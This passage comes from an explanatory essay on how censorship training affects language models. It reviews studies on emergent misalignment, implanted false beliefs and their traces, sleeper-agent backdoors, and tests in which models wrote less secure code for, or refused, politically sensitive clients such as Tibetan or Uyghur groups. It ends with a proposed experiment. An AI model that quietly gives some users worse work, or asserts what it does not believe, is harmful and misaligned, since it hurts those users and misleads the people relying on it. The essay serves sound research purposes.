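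The correlations are harder to interpret. A fact that the model held very firmly at the start would probably survive training better and also conflict more with the false answers, so the strength of the original belief could explain both. The results of the two experiments are also not fully consistent. With single facts, the models behaved worse when the probe still favoured the truth. With graded answers, misalignment rose as the training answers became more wrong, even though the probe became worse at telling wrong answers from right ones and only the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. Whether a belief counts as surviving therefore depends on which measure a researcher chooses, and twelve facts are too few to settle which measure is right.

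Checking the training data beforehand would not have prevented the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any set of false statements, although it flagged at least three-quarters of a set of dangerous medical advice. A method based on the model's activations detected that the data was false but could not predict which set would cause more misalignment.

Other researchers doubt that training on bad examples gives a model a new character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data, as measured by the original model's activations. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and bad behaviour averaged −0.73. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after some common remedies, models passed ordinary tests but still misbehaved when a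 prompt contained cues from the harmful training. If both studies are right, a model trained to lie about Chinese history might behave well in most conversations but badly in those about China.

### A dilemma for censors

The results suggest that each way of making a model deny an event has its own drawbacks. Training the model to assert the denial is simple, but the model may retain the true information and become less honest on other subjects. Giving it a coherent false history does less harm to its conduct, but makes it more likely to rely on the falsehood in other tasks, such as advising a historian or a diplomat. This method also takes more work, because the false history has to account for everything that followed the event.

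The dilemma is worst for famous events, because censors most want to deny them and a model's original beliefs about them are strongest. A model might not come to believe a false history of the Tiananmen crackdown even after training on 40,000 documents that present it as true, and a failed attempt could leave the model asserting what it does not believe.

A false story may also be easy for outsiders to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of five false claims implanted through finetuning. One was the political claim that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected. Slocum and colleagues found that their models brought up false claims in loosely related conversations, and often revealed them when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. The researchers reduced the problem by mixing ordinary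 text into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special marker, so that the model learned to volunteer the claim mainly when it saw the marker.

None of these experiments tested political censorship. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave it for future work and point out that learning to deflect a question differs from learning to contradict a fact. They also did not test training on synthetic documents. A censor who makes a model refuse to answer, or defend the crackdown without denying it, may avoid most of the conflict between what the model says and what it believes.

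*Knowingly Wrong* tested Qwen3.6, and the result is slightly reassuring. Casademunt and colleagues had found that earlier Qwen models deny politically sensitive facts that they appear to know, which is the combination that *Knowingly Wrong* links to bad conduct. Qwen3.6 also gives official Chinese positions. Yet after training on the mildest mathematical errors, it gave misaligned answers only 4% of the time, so it is very unlikely to have been badly misaligned beforehand. Either Alibaba's political training did not cause broad misalignment, or its ordinary safety training removed it, or the misalignment appears only in conversations about China, which the general test questions would probably miss.

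### Less secure code for sensitive clients

The closest thing to evidence of such damage in a real censored model comes from tests of the code it writes. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security firm CrowdStrike tested the full DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's external filters. The firm gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the system prompt that said who the code was for but had no bearing on the task.

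Without such a phrase, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike also reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. When CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur group, the model built a working site but left the administrator's page open to anyone. Sites for a football fan club had some flaws, but they were much milder.

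The statistical evidence is weaker than the headline figure of "up to 50%" suggests. CrowdStrike ran each of the 50 tasks five times, producing 250 programs per phrase. If all 250 were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for Tibet about once in 35 comparisons. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the prompt, so three or four such gaps would be expected even if the phrases had no effect, and it does not mention correcting for this. But chance would not make large gaps more likely for subjects that are taboo in China, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed the same pattern more strongly.

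CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and this association made its code worse. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. Training a model to refuse such clients might therefore affect its code more directly, by making it do a worse job when it stops short of refusing.

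Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder looks like a partial replication with another company's model. Qwen3-Coder wrote more hackable programs for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) adds that the model's apps were 28% more likely to expose users' private data to other users when the client was a Hong Kong democracy group. Luria argues that the model's political alignment caused these gaps, because they disappeared after Hirundo retrained the model to remove it. But retraining changes many things at once. To support Luria's claim, Hirundo would have to retrain a second copy on non-political examples and show that the gaps remained.

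Both companies benefit from such findings, since CrowdStrike sells security products and Hirundo sells repaired models. A third test, by the American consultancy Booz Allen, gave mixed results. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote somewhat less secure code for a user who claimed to work for the government, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for that user. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the best overall security score, ahead of Claude, although Moonshot has to follow the same Chinese rules as MiniMax and DeepSeek. Booz Allen also does much of its business with the US government, and it calls its results a snapshot from one experiment.

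Some people suspect sabotage, and Anthropic researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a trigger appears and then write insecure code. Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* quotes a researcher who finds it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers did this on purpose with the triggers that Booz Allen tested. Booz Allen found no proof of deliberate flaws, and points to censored training data and companies' methods for steering their models.

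Censorship explains some of these results better than others. China censors discussion of Tibet and Falun Gong, but not of American defence contractors. If a model really does write worse code for those contractors, the cause may be hostility towards the United States in its training text, rather than training to avoid forbidden topics. No independent group seems to have repeated CrowdStrike's or Hirundo's test on the same model with the same prompts.

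### Censoring one topic and measuring the rest

Researchers could settle much of this question by censoring one topic in a model that has no political censorship, then testing the model's other beliefs and its conduct. They would train several copies of the model, each on the same amount of text about the Tiananmen crackdown.

| Copy | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| Control | Describe the crackdown accurately |
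| Refusal | Decline to discuss it |
| Official defence | Say that the government restored order and was right to do so |
| Instructed denial | Say that nothing happened, with no supporting story |
| Coherent denial | Treat as real a detailed history in which nothing happened |

The researchers would use questions, related tasks and a probe to measure each copy's belief that the crackdown happened. They would then ask about Zhao Ziyang, the embargoes and the Hong Kong vigils, Chinese history before 1989, and unrelated subjects such as chemistry. To test conduct, they would use ordinary questions first and then questions that mention China or 1989, in both Chinese and English. They would also ask each copy to write the same programs for clients in Beijing, Lhasa and Toronto, and have people who don't know which client the code was for check a sample of it.

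They should train each copy several times, because one unlucky run could be mistaken for an effect of censorship. They should also repeat the experiment with an obscure protest and with a famous event that has no political significance, such as a World Cup final. If denying the football result did as much damage as denying the crackdown, the damage would come from the falsehood rather than its political content.

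If the instructed denial made a model less honest on other subjects and the refusal did not, the findings of *Knowingly Wrong* would apply to censorship, and a censor would have a practical reason to prefer refusals to false denials. If the refusal and the official defence also led to worse code for clients in Lhasa, censorship would damage the model's other work even without outright falsehoods.
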